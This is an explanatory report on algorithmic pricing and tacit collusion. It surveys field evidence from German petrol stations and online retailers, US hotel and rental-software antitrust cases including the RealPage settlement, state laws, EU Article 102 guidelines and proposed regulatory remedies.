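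Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, found two ways to prevent this overcharging. Firms can keep making random price changes, which breaks the correlation and brings prices to the competitive level but reduces the firms' revenue. If a firm instead includes its competitors' prices in its estimates, the market also becomes competitive, and that firm earns more than those that ignore their competitors. Firms therefore have a good reason to include competitors' prices whenever they can see them, so the overcharging seems most likely where prices are hard to observe.

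### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, whose prices are public under national disclosure rules. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record lists which stations bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for sudden changes in how stations set their prices.

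Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, summarise the method. The team measured how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, the team found the week with the clearest break in the station's behaviour. If the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks were in the summer of 2017.

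A station might buy software because its market is already changing, which would distort a simple comparison of margins before and after adoption. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of its head office's support, which should depend little on conditions at any one station. The method could still mislead if brands changed other parts of their pricing policy at the same time.

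Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. According to Clark and Ershov, the increase in those areas was almost 40% compared with areas where no station adopted. In an earlier working paper, Assad estimated the increase at 28% for two-station areas. The increase is similar to estimates of coordination's effect on margins in other petrol markets.

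### Online retail

Pricing software can raise prices even if only one seller has a fast version. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five large US online retailers, some of which changed prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour. *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*, published by the US think tank Brookings, gives the example of a fast retailer that always charges $3 less than its rival. The rival cannot win customers by cutting its price, because the fast retailer will immediately go lower. The rival may as well charge more, and then the fast retailer can too. The fast seller has outmanoeuvred the slow one, but MacKay and Brown stressed in a letter to the UK competition authority that the firms in this situation "are not colluding".

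Pricing software may also lower prices at first. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied automated repricing on Amazon and found that sellers cut their prices by about 17% when they began using it, and market prices fell by about 10%. Software companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to get competitors to raise theirs, and competitors often did. People designed these strategies for that purpose, so they resemble the OECD's signalling type more than its self-learning type.

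Recent evidence is mixed. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports evidence that prices might be lower when software sets both prices and advertising bids, possibly because software that weakens competition for advertising also reduces sellers' costs. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied US firms more broadly and found that those that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. They inferred adoption from job advertisements that listed AI pricing skills, so they could not tell what the software did or whether a firm's competitors used it.

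### Why did margins rise?

The German study comes closest to separating collusion from other causes. If the software only predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations with no local competitors, but they did not. If prices rose because one station could change them faster than its rival, margins should have risen when one of two stations adopted the software, but they rose only when both did. The estimation error that Baek and colleagues described is possible, but developers advertise that their software uses competitors' prices.

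The data also contain some evidence of retaliation. In areas where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. The software may have learned this response, or its developers may have programmed it to match price cuts.

Competing stations may also have used the same software. Many German stations adopted a program from one supplier, a2i Systems, according to Harrington (2024). Assad and colleagues could not see which program each station used, so they could not distinguish the OECD's self-learning type from parallel pricing through a common supplier. They also could not force a seller to undercut its rivals to test deterrence, as Calvano and colleagues had done.

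## Which types can competition law reach?

Competition law reaches collusion mainly through its ban on agreements between competitors. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. US courts read these words to require an agreement, which the Supreme Court has described as a "meeting of minds" or "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal in itself, without proof of harm. Courts judge most other restraints under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

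Article 101 of the EU treaty covers "agreements" and "concerted practices". As the OECD summarised the European case law, an agreement needs a common will, expressed explicitly or implicitly. A concerted practice is looser but still involves direct or indirect contact meant to influence what a competitor does.

Parallel pricing alone meets neither standard, because rivals may raise prices together when their costs rise, or when each expects the others to follow. US plaintiffs who have no direct evidence of an agreement must therefore also show "plus factors". These include a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm that was competing, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two prove little, because they fit tacit collusion as well as they fit an agreement.

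### Sorting by software and sorting by agreement

The OECD's four types describe what the software does, not whether there was an agreement. Ezrachi and Stucke instead sort cases by the evidence of agreement and intent. Their four scenarios overlap with the OECD's types as follows.

| Scenario | What people do | Evidence of agreement | OECD types it can involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Strong | Monitoring, parallel, signalling |
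| Hub and spoke | Rely on the same supplier's software as their competitors | Mixed | Parallel |
| Predictable agent | Each install software that reacts predictably to rivals, expecting prices to rise | Weak, though intent may be clear | Monitoring, parallel, signalling |
| Autonomous machine | Each give a program the goal of profit and leave the method to it | None | Self-learning |

Parallel algorithms fit the second scheme worst because they can fall into several of its categories. If cartel members write a common pricing rule, the software is a messenger. If they buy the rule from one supplier, the arrangement may be a hub and spokes. If one firm copies the market leader, its program is a predictable agent. The software might behave identically in all three cases, but the first is a crime in the United States and the last is probably lawful everywhere. Some self-learning programs also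 belong outside the bottom row. Competitors that buy the same learning program from one supplier and let it train on their combined data look much more like a hub and its spokes.

### Cartels that use software

Competition law can easily reach monitoring software used to police a cartel, because the cartel agreement is already illegal. The OECD expected authorities to assess the software together with the infringement it supports, as US prosecutors and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority did with the Amazon poster sellers. Investigators may need help understanding the code, but existing law is enough. The same software is much harder to challenge if a firm installs it on its own initiative to match competitors' price cuts.

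### One supplier, many competitors

Two US appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about software from the same supplier, Cendyn Group. Cendyn's program recommends hotel room prices and can upload them automatically.

The first case concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations, but a trial judge dismissed this claim. The guests appealed only on a second claim, that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices. Judge Bea (2025) rejected it in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, writing for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Nevada and other western states. He reasoned that a licence to receive advice leaves each hotel with the same freedom and incentive to undercut its rivals as before. He compared the software to a market research firm that several hotels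 happen to hire.

Eleven months later, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a three-judge Third Circuit panel reinstated a similar case against Atlantic City casino-hotels. Many of the alleged facts were the same. Both groups of guests cited Cendyn's statement that its clients accept 90% of its recommendations, both groups of hotels had adopted the software over ten years or more, and all the hotels could override it.

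The cases differed in two main ways. The Atlantic City guests still claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other. They also alleged that Cendyn's software used each hotel's private, current price and occupancy data to recommend prices to competing hotels. The Las Vegas guests had not alleged such pooling, and Bea noted that his analysis might change if they had.

The Atlantic City guests alleged that each hotel knew the others were supplying private data and receiving prices based on it. They also alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. This would be odd for competing casino-hotels, because an empty room also means one fewer customer for the casino. A former Cendyn executive had publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Staff allegedly needed special permission to override a price, and Cendyn scored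 hotels on how often they did so.

The Third Circuit could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' failure to cut prices. That seems too strong, since Baek and colleagues showed that firms misreading their own sales data can also drift to the monopoly price. But the guests did not have to rule out every other explanation. At this stage the judges had to assume the allegations were true, and they made no finding about how the software works.

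The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the defendants, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formula in a spreadsheet. The judges replied that the guests had alleged much more than a common formula. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2017. Under that test, if "a guy named Bob" may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then advise them all on what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

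*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict between the two courts that might interest the Supreme Court, which had declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026. But the conflict is narrower than the outcomes suggest. The Ninth Circuit never ruled on whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with each other, and both courts accept that competitors who agree to follow a supplier's recommendations break the law even if they remain free to reject those recommendations. The Ninth Circuit also left open how the law treats a firm that hands over its pricing decisions altogether.

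### The RealPage settlement

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to set rents and built in features that limited rent decreases. The parties proposed a settlement in November 2025, without any admission by RealPage. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage:

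- must stop using other owners' private data when its software calculates a rent, with a narrow exception for buildings that have little rental history of their own;
- may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases;
- may not let its models identify geographic differences finer than those between states;
- must give any limit on daily price changes the same size in both directions;
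- may not reward landlords for accepting a recommended rent or make it harder to reject one;
- may not discuss pricing strategies at meetings of its landlord customers, and must accept a monitor appointed by the court.

The court seems to have approved the settlement in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. Some landlords in the same lawsuit have also settled. The judge approved Greystar's settlement in March, according to Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026), and issued a final judgment for LivCor by July, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

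The settlement still lets RealPage use public data, including rents that competing landlords advertise. One critic, quoted by Common Dreams, called the deal a "sham" and argued that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. RealPage's lawyer told National Mortgage Professional that the company denies wrongdoing and that the department had accepted its product changes as lawful. The settlement makes it harder for one supplier to coordinate landlords through their private records, but it would not restrict programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, which reached high prices without private data from competitors.

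### State laws

California and New York have gone further than the settlement. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitor data, public or private, to influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. It also forbids coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price, and makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive the stage at which the Las Vegas case failed. Plaintiffs must still allege a plausible conspiracy, but they need not allege facts tending to rule out that the defendants acted independently.

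New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that gathers and analyses information from several landlords. Using the software is itself the violation, so a court does not have to infer an agreement from rents that rose together. The law may also prohibit software that only improves landlords' forecasts, which would most hurt new landlords with few records of their own.

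### Signals and copied prices

The law on signalling is unclear. The airlines accused of bargaining through fare data settled, so no court decided whether their filings amounted to an agreement. According to the OECD, it is doubtful in many countries whether one firm's public price announcement can count as an agreement. The European concept of a concerted practice seems broader, since it includes indirect contact. A price that appears for a few seconds at night, when only rivals' programs will see it, would also be hard to defend as information for customers.

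The OECD paper floated a bolder theory, that installing a program to copy a leader's price could count as an offer to collude, which the leader could accept by raising its price. Under this theory, an arrangement that two of the paper's three authors thought lawful almost everywhere would become an agreement. But the leader would behave the same way if it had simply noticed that its rivals always follow, so a court would have trouble telling whether it had accepted an offer or just made a sensible business decision.

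US authorities can also act where firms have made no agreement, under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". The FTC has used it against firms that invited a competitor to collude, even when the competitor did not accept. Ezrachi and Stucke suggested using it against a firm that designed its algorithm to achieve an anticompetitive result, or knew that one was likely. This would suit the predictable agent, where an email or design document may reveal the firm's purpose. It would help much less against a learning program whose owner only told it to seek profit.

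### Prices that programs find for themselves

Who is responsible for a self-learning program is a separate question from whether anyone has broken the law. The legal scholar Salil Mehra listed three candidates for responsibility: the program, the people who deploy it, or nobody. Current law treats software as a tool, so the company that uses it is responsible for what it does. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, warned in 2017 that companies could not escape responsibility "by hiding behind a computer program". But even if a company accepts full responsibility for its program, it has done nothing that Section 1 or Article 101 forbids if the program tracked public prices and learned to keep its own price high. The hotel and rent cases do not test this point because each concerns competitors that used the same supplier's software.

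Europe has one route that needs no agreement. Article 102 of the treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together through tacit coordination. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, set out four conditions:

1. The firms can arrive at a common understanding of how to coordinate.
2. They can see whether the others are keeping to it.
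3. A credible threat deters them from departing from it.
4. Neither customers nor outside competitors can upset the result.

The Commission wrote that algorithms may help meet the first condition even where firms differ, and the second by making markets easier to observe. It said their spread "may lead to more findings of collective dominance". But it acknowledged that authorities have rarely enforced Article 102 against tacit coordination, and it cited no case involving an algorithm.

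Dominance is lawful until a firm abuses it, and the guidelines deal only with abuses that exclude competitors. Customers who pay too much would need a case about excessive prices. The guidelines' account of dominance applies to such a case, but their account of abuse does not. The third condition may be even harder to meet. The Commission does not require proof of actual retaliation, and the prospect of a return to normal competition can be enough. But the 2026 audit of Q-learning found that almost none of the trained pairs would deter a well-planned deviation. If prices are high because neither program has learned to earn more by cutting them, the firms are not collectively dominant under this test.

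### Do authorities need new powers?

At the 2017 roundtable, authorities broadly agreed that existing law could deal with explicit collusion carried out by software, but they disagreed about tacit collusion. According to the OECD, some participants wanted to reconsider the legal treatment of tacit collusion, the meaning of "agreement", or liability for what programs do. Others replied that it was too early to say the law had a gap because nobody yet knew how large the problem was. Russia's authority reported that resellers' pricing software threatened to make coordination easier, and Singapore's had reached a similar view, but neither established how often this happened.

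The largest authorities have since tried to apply existing law more broadly. The US government supported the Las Vegas guests in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2024), but the guests lost. The European Commission explained in guidelines how Article 102 might apply, and it expanded the discussion of tacit collusion in the final version, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*.

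The OECD noted that authorities in the United Kingdom, Iceland and Mexico can already investigate a whole market and impose remedies without first proving that a firm broke the law. This power is better suited to the gap in competition law because an authority using it would not need to decide whether two programs were colluding or merely failing to find a better price. The drawback is that firms may have to change how they do business even if they have done nothing illegal.

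Merger control could also prevent some collusion. Authorities worry most about tacit collusion when a merger reduces three competitors to two. The OECD suggested that where algorithms are common, they might also examine mergers that leave three or four. This would risk blocking some harmless mergers that would have lowered costs.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy would be a wider definition of agreement. The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in 2011 that the law should not depend on whether firms communicated, because coordination that raises prices does the same economic damage however they achieve it. Judge Richard Posner warned against treating tacit collusion like express collusion. In practice, it would be hard to say what a firm must do to comply. A court can order competitors to stop talking, but it can hardly order a seller to ignore the fact that its rival will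 match a price cut. Even the wider definition might miss programs that reach high prices by mistake, because they have not coordinated.

A price cap, which the OECD also discussed, would work whatever the cause of the high price. But the regulator would have to estimate the competitive price and keep updating it. A cap set too low may lead firms to cut investment or leave the market, while one set too high gives sellers an obvious price to settle on, which fast software alone does not provide.

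Some experts at the roundtable proposed slowing price changes so that customers could respond to a price cut before rivals matched it. The OECD's formula suggests that a short delay would achieve little. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a rule that held prices for a day would make the monopoly price unsustainable only in markets with more than about 3,650 equal firms. The same rule would do more against the fast retailers that Brown and MacKay studied, because their advantage comes from moving before slower competitors. But it would also stop sellers from quickly discounting food that is about to spoil or rooms still empty in the evening.

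Regulators could instead restrict what a program may react to, for example by barring it from following an individual competitor's latest price. That might work on Q-learning programs, which generally needed a memory of past prices to keep prices high. But the rule could also encourage high prices, since ignoring competitors' prices led the firms in Baek and colleagues' model to overcharge.

Calvano and colleagues proposed testing a firm's algorithm directly. An authority could run the program in a simulated market, force a rival to undercut it and observe the response. Such a test might mislead, because most of the trained programs in the Q-learning audit also cut their prices when a rival raised its price. The result would also depend on which rival the authority chose, since the programs seldom kept prices high with a new partner. If the authority tested only whether prices were high,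 it would not have to decide whether a price cut was punishment, but it would be regulating prices and would need to know the competitive level.

The OECD noted further difficulties with inspecting algorithms. The code may instruct a program to maximise profit without instructing it to collude, and a learning program may have changed by the time an auditor finishes inspecting it. Forcing firms to publish their code could make matters worse by helping competitors copy it. The roundtable suggested an easier option, which was to audit the data that a program uses. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a hotel's recommended price depends on its competitors' private bookings, but the same audit would find nothing wrong with two learning programs that keep prices high using only public data.
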